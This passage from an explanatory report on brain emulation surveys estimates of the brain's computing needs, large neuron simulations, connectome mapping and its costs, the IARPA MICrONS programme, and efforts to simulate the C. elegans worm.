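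A comparison with image-recognition networks gives a very different estimate. One efficient network needs about 10<sup>9</sup> operations to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed would take 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If the network did everything the visual cortex does, the whole brain would need only 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and such networks made mistakes that people do not make. Carlsmith treats the comparison as weak evidence that his range is not much too low.

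He concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed.

### Dendrites and the higher estimates

The strongest reason to doubt the lower figures is what dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input, may compute. A point neuron is a fair substitute for a real one if dendrites only pass signals along to be added up. But if each branch combines its inputs in its own way, one neuron may compute as much as a small network.

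David Beniaguev and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tested this in a 2021 paper in *Neuron*. They took a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output from its inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. The team then removed the model cell's NMDA receptors, which respond to a chemical signal only when the voltage around them is already high enough. Without these receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

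Working from an earlier version of the paper, Carlsmith calculated that this approach could imply about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for the brain, or 10<sup>10</sup> for each neuron. The total is 10,000 times the top of his own range. But Beniaguev and colleagues showed only that a large network can imitate the cell, and a calculation that needs less computing power might do so too. Their network also imitated a model of a neuron, which a computer can already run by solving the model's equations.

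In his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) collects many other estimates. Some come from people who planned to simulate a brain, including Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project, and an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha.

| Estimate | Operations a second | What the computer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | The brain's work, using efficient programs |
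| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10<sup>16</sup>, with an upper bound of 10<sup>19</sup> | Process signals at synapses |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | Process synaptic signals, firing and learning |
| IBM, 2009 | Over 10<sup>18</sup> | Simulate a human brain in real time |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> | Simulate spiking neurons, or the chemistry inside each cell |
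| Markram, 2018 | 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> | Simulate a brain's molecules in real time |

The estimates differ mostly because people wanted to reproduce different things. Sandberg and Bostrom's range in the table matches the levels of detail that most experts at their workshop thought necessary. The two ends of that range differ by a factor of ten million, and we can't tell which level is right from a hardware forecast.

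Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, provides a rough ceiling on the brain's computing power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for roughly 10<sup>22</sup> erasures a second. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain's abilities takes more operations than this, although he does not consider the argument conclusive. Markram's figure is tens of millions of times higher because his program would have to calculate the movements of molecules, which happen in real tissue without being calculated.

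### Why memory and communication run out first

Zanichelli and colleagues made a more practical estimate of the speed and memory needed to run particular models of neurons. For each mouse neuron, they allowed 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The low end is for a point neuron, and the high end is for a neuron divided into five electrical compartments, which can capture some of what happens in dendrites. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives the following totals.

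| | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s |
| Memory | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes |

The human column is based on the assumption that a human neuron takes as much computing power to simulate as a mouse neuron. If it has more synapses, it will take more, because synapses often account for most of the computation.

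In theory, an existing machine could run a human-sized model of this kind. The American supercomputer El Capitan can do 1.74 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s and has over 5,400 terabytes of fast memory. The model would need 1.5% to 20% of its speed and 24% to 48% of its memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent AI chip from Nvidia, is fast enough for a mouse-sized model but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would have to be spread over four to eight chips.

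Another problem with spreading a model over many chips is that the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A neuron sends its spikes to thousands of others, many of them on different chips. A typical simulation updates every neuron and synapse about once every tenth of a millisecond. When a spike arrives, the receiving chip has to fetch the strength of the synapse from memory, and then it may do only a single addition.

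Faster processors do not solve this. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak arithmetic speed has improved about threefold, the speed at which chips read memory 1.6-fold, and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates give improvements of about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Engineers call the gap between processor and memory speeds the memory wall.

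Moravec had not expected this gap between memory and speed. In 1998 he wrote that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction they could carry out in a second. He thought the brain fitted the same pattern, since 100 trillion synapses holding one byte each would match his estimate that the brain's computing power equalled 100 trillion instructions a second. El Capitan has only about 0.003 bytes for each operation it can carry out in a second.

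Memory was already a limit in 2005, when Eugene Izhikevich, a computational neuroscientist, simulated a network of 100 billion point neurons. Storing the strengths of all its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more than he had, so his program regenerated the wiring at every time step. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors.

A brain simulation could need more computing power than Zanichelli and colleagues estimate. Their estimates leave out neuromodulation, glial cells and lasting changes in synapses, so a brain simulated this way could not form new memories. The estimates also cover only the computation needed to run a finished model. Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable general figures for the computation needed to fit one to data. In machine learning, the equivalent step, training, takes far more computation than running the model. Carlsmith gives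 the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train.

### Computers designed for spikes

An event-driven simulation reduces the arithmetic by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. A synapse that receives one spike a second then needs one update a second, compared with 10,000 in a simulation that advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this can cut the arithmetic for a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller when many neurons fire at once. It is also smaller for detailed neuron models, because their voltages change continuously even between spikes.

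Neuromorphic computers build this idea into their hardware and usually keep each synapse's data close to the circuit that uses it. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 has a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. The University of Manchester's SpiNNaker instead connects a million small general-purpose processors through a network designed to carry spikes.

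Neuron counts make these machines look closer to a brain than they are. Seventy-five Hala Points would have as many neurons as a human brain, but each has only about 110 synapses per neuron. Matching even a low estimate of the brain's synapses, 100 trillion, would take nearly 800 Hala Points.

### The largest runs

Several teams have simulated networks with billions of neurons on general-purpose supercomputers. The table gives the main runs, along with Izhikevich's.

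| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Times slower than real time | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | About 1,000 trillion | Point | About 4 million | Statistical rules |
| IBM, "cat-scale", 2009 | 1.6 billion | 9 trillion | Point | 100 to 1,000 | Statistics from cat visual cortex |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Point, simplified to suit a chip design | About 1,500 | Generated, using a map of links between macaque brain regions |
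| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10 trillion | Point | About 2,400 | Random |
| K computer, human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | 578 | Rules drawn from anatomical measurements |
| Fudan University, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 65 to 119 | Human brain scans |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Branching, with many compartments | About 32 | Statistics from mouse data |

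None of the simulations ran as fast as a real brain. This matters for human-level AI because a machine that has to learn from experience needs a lot of it. At the Fudan model's best speed, simulating one year of brain activity would take 65 years.

The 2013 run on Japan's K computer was mainly a test of software. Researchers from Japan and the Jülich research centre in Germany used 82,944 processors, which took about 40 minutes to simulate one second of network activity. They connected the neurons at random, so the network did not represent any part of a brain.

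Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues had a more biological aim for the cerebellum model, which they ran on the same machine. They took cell densities and layer thicknesses from anatomical studies, and connected nearby neurons with a probability that fell with distance. They checked the model against a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model's Purkinje cells, the cerebellum's main output neurons, fired 50 to 80 times a second during the reflex. Animal experiments have found rates of 20 to 100 times a second.

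At Fudan University, Wenlian Lu and colleagues used 14,012 graphics chips to simulate a human brain. They divided the brain into cubes three millimetres across and used MRI scans to estimate how many neurons each cube contained and how strongly the cubes were connected. They gave most neurons 1,000 incoming synapses, but gave neurons in the brainstem and cerebellum only 100. The total of 47.8 trillion synapses is less than half the low estimate for a human brain. Each chip had 16 gigabytes of memory, so the machine had less than five bytes per synapse.

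Lu and colleagues tuned a smaller network first, then adjusted the full one until its activity resembled fMRI scans of people looking at pictures. These scans measure changes in blood flow, averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Across the cortex, the simulated signal had a correlation of 0.75 with the real one. The team then trained the model further to predict how people rated the emotional content of pictures, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.655 with the real ratings. But the team had fitted the model to the scans, and a blood-flow signal can't show whether individual neurons behave correctly.

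The mouse simulation on Fugaku, Japan's successor to the K computer, shows how much computing power extra detail requires. A team that included researchers from the Allen Institute gave each neuron branches and ion channels. Simulating 9 million neurons took most of Fugaku, which is capable of about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, and still ran about 32 times slower than real time. If the computing power needed grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a human brain in the same detail in real time would take about 300,000 Fugakus. Better software would reduce that number, but Fugaku's peak speed already exceeds all of Carlsmith's range, so his estimate can be right only if most of this detail is unnecessary.

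The next large runs may come from Jülich, home to JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer. In late 2025, researchers there reported that their software could scale on JUPITER to a network of about 20 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cerebral cortex.

### The dispute over IBM's cat

IBM announced its 2009 run at a supercomputing conference that November and described the network as exceeding the scale of a cat's cortex. Many news stories reported that IBM had simulated a cat's brain. Within days, Markram wrote an angry open letter to Bernard Meyerson, an IBM executive, calling the announcement a hoax.

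Markram objected that IBM had used point neurons rather than realistic ones. He added that others had already simulated larger networks of such neurons, and that running more of them on a bigger computer was no breakthrough in neuroscience. In his view, the model did not come close to a cat's brain, and IBM had misled the public by suggesting that it did.

IBM said it stood by the scientific integrity of the work. Modha's team was trying to develop a new kind of computer that would imitate the brain's efficiency and use far less power. To do that, it needed to show that its software could handle a network of this size, and the paper's claims were about numbers of neurons and synapses. The run won the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award.

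Markram was hardly neutral. His Blue Brain Project ran on an IBM supercomputer and competed for the same attention, and only four months earlier he had forecast a simulated human brain within ten years. But he was right to criticize the comparison with a cat. The network was like a cat's cortex only in its number of neurons, and IBM's comparison encouraged people to assume it was like a cat in other ways.

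IBM was more careful in its claims in 2012, when it ran a network with six times as many neurons as a human brain. The team said it had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain and had simplified neurons and synapses to meet engineering goals. The network was a test for the design that became the TrueNorth chip.

### The case for running a network at full size

Studying small networks could save money, but Markus Diesmann, a physicist at Jülich who took part in the 2013 run, argues that large networks often behave differently. If a modeller shrinks a network but keeps the number of inputs to each neuron, the neurons share more of their inputs and so tend to fire together more. If the modeller cuts the number of inputs instead, each one has to be stronger to keep the neurons active, which also changes the pattern of firing. In 2015 Sacha van Albada, Moritz Helias and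 Diesmann showed that a modeller can often preserve average activity when shrinking a network, but can preserve the correlations between neurons only within limits.

Diesmann's argument is a good reason to build brain-sized simulations as scientific instruments. Testing a theory about how regions of the cortex work together may require a simulation in which every region has its proper number of neurons. But a full-sized network won't necessarily think. Thomas Nowotny, who develops simulation software at the University of Sussex, distinguishes between being able to run a simulation the size of a brain and being able to simulate the brain.

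The runs support him. They show that existing computers can hold and update as many simple neurons as a human brain contains, though slowly. None of the teams reported a network that could do intellectual work, and most did not try to build one. A faster computer would have run the same networks in less time, but the teams still would not have known which neurons to connect, because nobody has mapped the individual connections of a whole mouse, cat or human brain.

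## Mapping the brain's wiring

The fruit fly is the largest animal whose whole brain researchers have mapped down to individual synapses. In mice and humans, they have mapped pieces of cortex about the size of a grain of sand. The same methods could in principle map a whole mouse brain, but the cost would be enormous, and by one estimate nearly all of the money would pay for correcting the mapping software's mistakes.

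### How researchers make a connectome

Two recent projects each mapped about a cubic millimetre of cortex. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) mapped tissue from a mouse in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) mapped tissue from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. A surgeon had removed her tissue to reach a damaged area beneath it.

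Technicians preserve, or fix, the tissue with chemicals. They then stain it with heavy metals, which show up under an electron microscope, and set it in resin to make it hard enough to cut. Fixing works well for tracing connections. But it distorts the finest structures, such as the thin branches of astrocytes, a type of glial cell, according to *BRAINCELL modelling platform for stochastic nanoscale organisation and dynamic extracellular signalling* (2026).

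A machine then cuts the block into slices. The mouse team cut 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, over 12 days. People watched the machine around the clock in shifts, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row, because such a gap can make it impossible to tell where a thin axon continues. The team also had to change the knife partway through, which left the data in two parts.

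Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices and produced 2 petabytes of data, or 2 million gigabytes. The team joined about 95 million images and lined up each slice with the next, using neural networks to correct for folds and cracks.

Tracing software can make a split error, which breaks one neuron into pieces, or a merge error, which joins pieces of different neurons. Engineers can adjust the software to make fewer splits, but then it makes more merges. Shapson-Coe and colleagues compared two settings on 104 human neurons. Proofreaders had to fix an average of 238 splits and 400 merges per neuron with one setting, and 504 splits and 257 merges with the other.

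Other software detects synapses. In the mouse sample it found about 89% of them, and 96% of those it reported were real. In the human sample it missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones. This uneven error is a problem for brain models because a network with too little inhibition can become far too active.

Proofreading takes the most labour. The software traced the mouse's dendrites accurately but often lost track of axons, which can be very thin. Bae and colleagues report that an axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections and that a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week, so one axon takes between a day and two and a half weeks. By September 2024, people and programs had made more than a million corrections, but only 1,433 of the roughly 84,000 neurons in the part of the sample where the team was working had proofread axons. At the same rate, one person would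 need roughly 300 to 4,000 years to finish the rest.

The fly brain was much easier to proofread. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* that the work took about 33 person-years, or less than half an hour per neuron. Fly researchers, dedicated teams and volunteers shared it. When proofreaders checked 826 of the neurons again, they changed very little. But fly neurons are small. A typical one has about 0.7 millimetres of branches in total, while the longest excitatory axon that proofreaders followed in the mouse sample was 18.9 millimetres long.

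### What the images leave out

An electron microscope shows the shapes of cells and the places where they meet, but very little about their molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues list what is missing: which neurotransmitters a neuron releases, which receptors the next cell has, where the ion channels are, and which proteins distinguish one type of cell from another. These help determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires.

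Researchers can fill some of these gaps by inference. For the fly, software used the images to predict which of six transmitters each neuron releases. Dorkenwald and colleagues assumed that each neuron releases only one, although some fly neurons release more. They treated neurons that release acetylcholine as excitatory and those that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory. The predictions seem accurate on the whole but may be wrong for any particular synapse.

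The fly map also leaves out many chemical synapses, as well as electrical synapses, which the images were not sharp enough to show. The software detected about 130 million chemical synapses in the brain. Proofreaders could attach 94% of them to the neuron sending the signal, but only 45% to the neuron receiving it, because many of the receiving twigs remained loose fragments. The finished connectome has 54.5 million synapses. For most analyses, the team ignored connections with fewer than five synapses, since these are more likely to be mistakes.

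These gaps are one reason that the worm and fly maps don't, by themselves, predict how those animals' neurons behave.

### What researchers have mapped so far

| Map | Year | Size | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons, about 10,000 synapses | Complete, assembled from several animals |
| Fly larva, whole brain | 2023 | About 3,000 neurons, 500,000 synapses | Complete |
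| Adult female fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 neurons, 54.5 million synapses | All neurons proofread, many twigs still loose |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | 2024 | About 16,000 neurons, 150 million synapses | 104 neurons fully proofread |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | About 120,000 neurons, 524 million synapses | 1,433 neurons with proofread axons |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2025 | Over 166,000 neurons | Complete |

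Researchers have since mapped the wiring of about ten individual worms, of both sexes and at several stages of development. Several teams have also imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and are still tracing its neurons and proofreading the results. In May 2026, the Allen Institute still described the adult fly map as the most advanced complete map of a brain.

The 2024 sample has a volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres. A human brain has a volume of about 1.3 million cubic millimetres, so the sample is about 0.00008% of it, or one part in 1.2 million. Zanichelli and colleagues give this share as 0.00007% in one place, which is roughly right, and as 0.000001% in another, which is about 80 times too small. The 104 neurons that the team fully proofread are about one in 800 million of the neurons in a human brain.

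The mouse sample is a much larger share of the mouse brain, about 0.2%. The next projects are meant to cover 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of the brain.

### The cost of a whole mouse or human brain

Mapping the worm, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli et al., 2025). The figure for recent work on larval zebrafish is about $100. The summary published with the report extends the trend towards $1 by 2030.

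| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Cost at $1 per neuron | $70 million | $86 billion |
| Image data | About 1 exabyte | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |
| Image data, compressed 128 times | About 8 petabytes | 16 to 22 exabytes |

The projection that the cost per neuron will fall to $1 by 2030 is very optimistic. The cost fell about 165-fold in roughly forty years, halving about every five years on average. At that rate, it would reach $1 around 2060. Reaching $1 by 2030 would require it to halve about every nine months. AI tracing may have made recent progress faster than the long-run average, but the cost of mapping a zebrafish larva is a poor guide to the cost for mammals, whose neurons are larger and more intricate.

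The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, made a separate estimate for the mouse in 2023. According to Asimov Press, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, or at least 95% of the total, and the project could take 17 years. The total comes to between $100 and $300 per neuron.

Wellcome's plan was to run 20 electron microscopes for about five years. At the speed of the five that imaged the mouse sample, 20 would need more than 60 years, so the plan depends on much faster machines. Even with those, imaging a human brain would take 20 microscopes about 13,000 years, so a human project would need thousands of them.

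An exabyte is a billion gigabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex produced about 2 petabytes of data. *On human nanoscale synaptome* points out that a whole mouse brain, at about 500 cubic millimetres, would produce 1 exabyte at that rate. Wellcome expected half as much. Zanichelli and colleagues report that AI-based compression has made such data up to 128 times smaller. If it worked equally well on a whole mouse brain, the 1 exabyte would shrink to about four times the size of the raw images of the cubic millimetre. Storing a mouse map would then be a much smaller problem than proofreading it, but storing a human map would still be a serious problem.

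### Could a mouse map cost $100 million?

According to the Asimov Press essay, three advances have made Wellcome's estimate obsolete, and a project could now map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron.

The first advance is expansion microscopy. Technicians infuse the tissue with a polymer that swells and enlarges it up to twenty times, so that they can see fine details with a light microscope instead of an electron microscope. The method also lets them label proteins, which would supply some of the molecular information that electron microscopy misses.

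E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, developed protein barcodes. Each neuron produces its own combination of proteins, and coloured antibodies make the combination visible. If an axon disappears at a gap in the images, software can look for a fragment with the same barcode on the other side.

The third is PATHFINDER, a Google Research program that automates much of the proofreading. According to the essay, it can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. A mouse brain contains about 500 billion cubic micrometres, so proofreading one would take about 7.4 million hours at that speed. The whole $100 million budget, which also has to cover the imaging, comes to about $13 for each of those hours. That budget might be plausible if the hours are mostly computer time, but not if they are mostly skilled human work.

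Teams have demonstrated parts of this plan separately. In a September 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues write that expansion microscopy has reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres, enough to trace all the neurons in a piece of mouse cortex. Other systems have imaged entire mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, but at lower resolution. Barcoding has worked as a proof of concept. As of that report, nobody had combined high resolution, high speed and barcodes across a whole mouse brain.

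They also say that the newest AI methods bring the cost of proofreading down to about the cost of imaging. If that held for a whole mouse, Wellcome's imaging budget would imply a total of $400 million to $600 million. That would be a huge saving, but the total would still be several times the essay's figure, so the rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper imaging. Max Schons wrote the essay and led the 2025 report, so the two are not independent. The report's summary lists a first mouse connectome among projects costing $100 million or more, which is also consistent with a much higher cost.

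Producing a complete mouse connectome for under $1 billion now looks possible, though it did not in 2023. The $100 million figure is a forecast about methods that nobody has yet run together at that scale.

### MICrONS: mapping cortex to improve machine learning

The mouse map came from Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), a programme meant to improve AI. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, asked for proposals in January 2015. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA is soliciting proposals for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) research* explains IARPA's reasoning. The best algorithms of the time were brittle and generalised poorly, whereas a brain can learn to recognise a whole class of things from one example. Artificial neural networks already resembled the brain in their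 general architecture, so IARPA presumed the important differences lay in the details.

Jacob Vogelstein, who ran the programme, told Quanta Magazine (2016) that he wanted to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse engineering the algorithms and computations of the brain". He explained in Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* (2016) that turning a theory of perception into a working program requires millions of small choices, and only some combinations work well. He hoped that data from real cortex would narrow the choices to a few that the brain might use.

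IARPA committed $100 million and chose three teams, each of which included neuroscientists and computer scientists:

- David Cox at Harvard planned to record from rats as they learned to recognise objects, then map the same tissue with an electron microscope.
- Tai Sing Lee at Carnegie Mellon and George Church at Harvard's Wyss Institute planned to label neurons with DNA barcodes and find connections by matching them. Nobody had made this work before. Carnegie Mellon's share was $12 million over five years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Joins IARPA Project To Reverse-Engineer Brain Algorithms* (2016).
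- Andreas Tolias at Baylor College of Medicine worked with the Allen Institute and Princeton University on a mouse. This team produced the map published in 2025.

David Mumford, a mathematician who had supervised Lee's doctorate but was not part of the programme, welcomed the plan to collect the data. He was more sceptical that anyone could transfer the findings to artificial neural networks.

At Baylor, the mouse sat on a treadmill with its head held still and watched film clips, sports videos and computer-generated scenes for about 84 minutes at a time. Over 14 sessions, the team used a glowing protein to record the activity of about 76,000 of the mouse's excitatory neurons. The mouse then went to the Allen Institute, where technicians removed the same piece of cortex, sliced it and imaged it, and researchers at Princeton traced the neurons.

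The teams then had to match neurons in the electron microscope images to the glowing cells in the recordings. Experts matched about 15,400 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods agreed with each other on matches for about 29,600, and these shared matches agreed with the experts' 89% of the time. Bae and colleagues traced 1,412 output synapses from one well-proofread neuron, and 365 of these led to cells whose activity the team had also recorded.

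MICrONS was a considerable success for neuroscience. In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, gave "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", along with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of an impossible request. MICrONS came close, although it recorded only some of the neurons and proofread the wiring of fewer. Researchers also used its software to map the fly's brain.

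Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the data to show that neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect with each other across different layers and visual areas. Earlier work had found this pattern on a smaller scale. The study relied on an artificial neural network that predicts how each neuron will respond to a video. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes a network of this kind and uses it to relate each neuron's function to its anatomy. These studies used machine learning to help neuroscience, while IARPA had set out to do the reverse.

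### What machine learning gained

According to IARPA's *MICrONS* page, the programme gave a first demonstration in mid-2019 that an algorithm informed by neuroscience could beat the state of the art. The page also says that by the end of the programme, the teams had delivered pattern-recognition algorithms that handled noise in difficult images better. It does not identify the 2019 algorithm or the test used.

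*Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019) describes a method of this kind. The researchers used responses from a mouse's primary visual cortex to estimate how similar the brain's responses to different images were. They then trained a network to classify images while penalising it when its own pattern of similarities differed from the mouse's:

total penalty = classification error + *α* × mismatch with the mouse

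The number *α* sets how much weight the mouse's data get. The trained network was more resistant to random noise and to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a classifier. But on one measure of resistance to such attacks it scored 0.0034, while the best defence available scored 0.029, more than eight times as much. The researchers suggested that combining the two approaches might do better still.

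Later work raised doubts about how much of the improvement depended on anything specific to a brain. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023), which Tolias co-wrote, proposed that networks trained to resemble the brain become more robust partly because they rely more on broad patterns and less on fine detail. Engineers could encourage this without using recordings from mouse brains.

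*Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) replaced the similarities from mouse neural data with simpler ones computed from the images' pixels. The two sets had a correlation of 0.83. Training on pixel similarities alone made a network somewhat more resistant to random noise and to one type of attack, but not to several others, so the mouse data may have contributed something the pixels did not.

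The gains in these experiments were modest and came from recordings of neural activity or from the images themselves. None of the methods used the wiring diagram.

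## Why a wiring diagram does not yield a working brain model

No one has built a working model of the roundworm *C. elegans*, although scientists have had its wiring diagram since 1986 and an ordinary laptop can run a model of its 302 neurons. Wiring and computing power are therefore not enough. The best models can crawl, and one can steer towards the source of a chemical. Real worms also move towards a preferred temperature, learn which smells go with food, and go through periods that resemble sleep, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe.

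Later teams corrected many mistakes in the 1986 map, but the models are still inadequate. The bigger obstacle is that the map omits information such as the strength of each synapse and how much input a neuron needs before it responds.

### Attempts to simulate the worm

The magazine Asterisk traces attempts to simulate a worm back to the 1990s. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University produced a simulated worm that responded to virtual pokes on the head. The group knew the wiring but not the electrical properties of the connections, so it used machine learning to find values that made the model respond as a real worm would. The model responded correctly to a poke, but this did not show that it would reproduce anything else a worm does.

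OpenWorm, the best-known project, began on 1 January 2010, when an engineer named Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience graduate student, saw the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had put together a team. Their stated aim was to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, *OpenWorm*, 2014). The team built the software in modules so that anyone could replace one part as better data arrived. One module simulates the neurons, and another simulates a soft body moving through fluid or gel.

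OpenWorm never had enough data to fill its modules. Patch clamping, the standard way to measure a cell's electrical properties, requires an electrode on each neuron, and researchers can record from about three neurons at once. Such recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team borrowed values from related channels in other animals. The simulated worm can crawl, but signals travel only from its neurons to its body, so it can't sense its own movements. Asterisk concluded in 2025 that the project had made no substantial progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, because the data did not exist.

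Larson had expected gaps, and in a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong he argued that an incomplete simulation was still worth building. He said modellers could guess, for example, which synapses were excitatory and correct the guesses later. Until then, experimenters could use the model to decide what to measure.

David Dalrymple, a graduate student at MIT, wanted to do the measuring first. In the same discussion he compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed. His project, Nemaload, relied on optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. He planned to perturb single neurons thousands of times and record how the rest of the network responded, while a statistical program used each result to choose the next experiment.

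Dalrymple's diagnosis has held up well, but his dates were badly wrong. He expected to finish in two or three years. He gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 2014 and a 99.8% chance that it would exist by the start of 2020, though he suspected that he was underestimating the work. According to Asterisk, he abandoned the project in 2012. Optical recording was still too slow and faint, and a living worm bends as it crawls, which makes it hard to track which glowing spot is which neuron.

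BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses OpenWorm's cell shapes and body model and adds the missing feedback from body to brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe its network as having 136 neurons, fewer than half of the worm's total, with 14 types of ion channel. The network drives a body with 96 muscles, which crawls in a realistic zigzag towards the source of a chemical. When Zhao and colleagues removed the synapses or the neurons' branches, the model no longer moved forward properly.

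The BAAIWorm team could check its neuron models against patch-clamp recordings for only five neurons. It set the parameters of the other 131 models by grouping neurons with similar functions. An optimisation program then searched for synapse properties that made the neurons' activity rise and fall together as it does in recordings from real worms. The team did not force each synapse to be excitatory or inhibitory according to its neurotransmitter. So although BAAIWorm reproduces one behaviour, many of its parameter values may differ from the real worm's.

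Another recent model, modWorm, includes the complete connectome. According to *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, it reproduces crawling forwards and backwards. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that accounts for neuropeptides. Neurons release these small protein-like molecules, which can act on cells that the neurons have no synapse with.

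### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

By 2023 researchers could carry out a large part of the experiment Dalrymple had proposed. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) engineered worms whose neurons all respond to purple light and glow when active. They held a worm still, stimulated one neuron for up to half a second, watched the others for 30 seconds, and moved on to the next. They did this with 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each. Counting each direction separately, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the worm's head.

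In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The remaining 94% can't all be counted as unconnected, because many pairs responded too variably, or too few times, for the team to decide either way. A response also doesn't prove a direct connection, since the signal may have passed through other neurons. In the responding pairs, the shortest route through the wiring diagram averaged 2.1 steps.

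To compare these results with the wiring, the team ran the same experiment on a computer model. They took the number of synapses from the connectome and estimated from gene activity which ones were excitatory. Pairs of neurons with large responses in the model tended to have larger responses in real worms, but the model was very bad at predicting the size of each response. Its *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time, was below 0.

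The team tested whether the model fitted poorly because the estimates of connection strength were wrong, even though the wiring was right. They used a program to find the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also signal outside synapses. They release neuropeptides and other substances that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. Worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* have trouble releasing these substances. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 such worms, the wiring predicted the neurons' responses somewhat better, though still not well. In 53 pairs of neurons, the second neuron reliably responded to the first in normal worms but reliably failed to respond in the mutants. These pairs may communicate entirely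 outside synapses. Their signals were about as fast as those between other pairs, although neuroscientists have mostly studied how neuropeptides slowly adjust a neuron's sensitivity.

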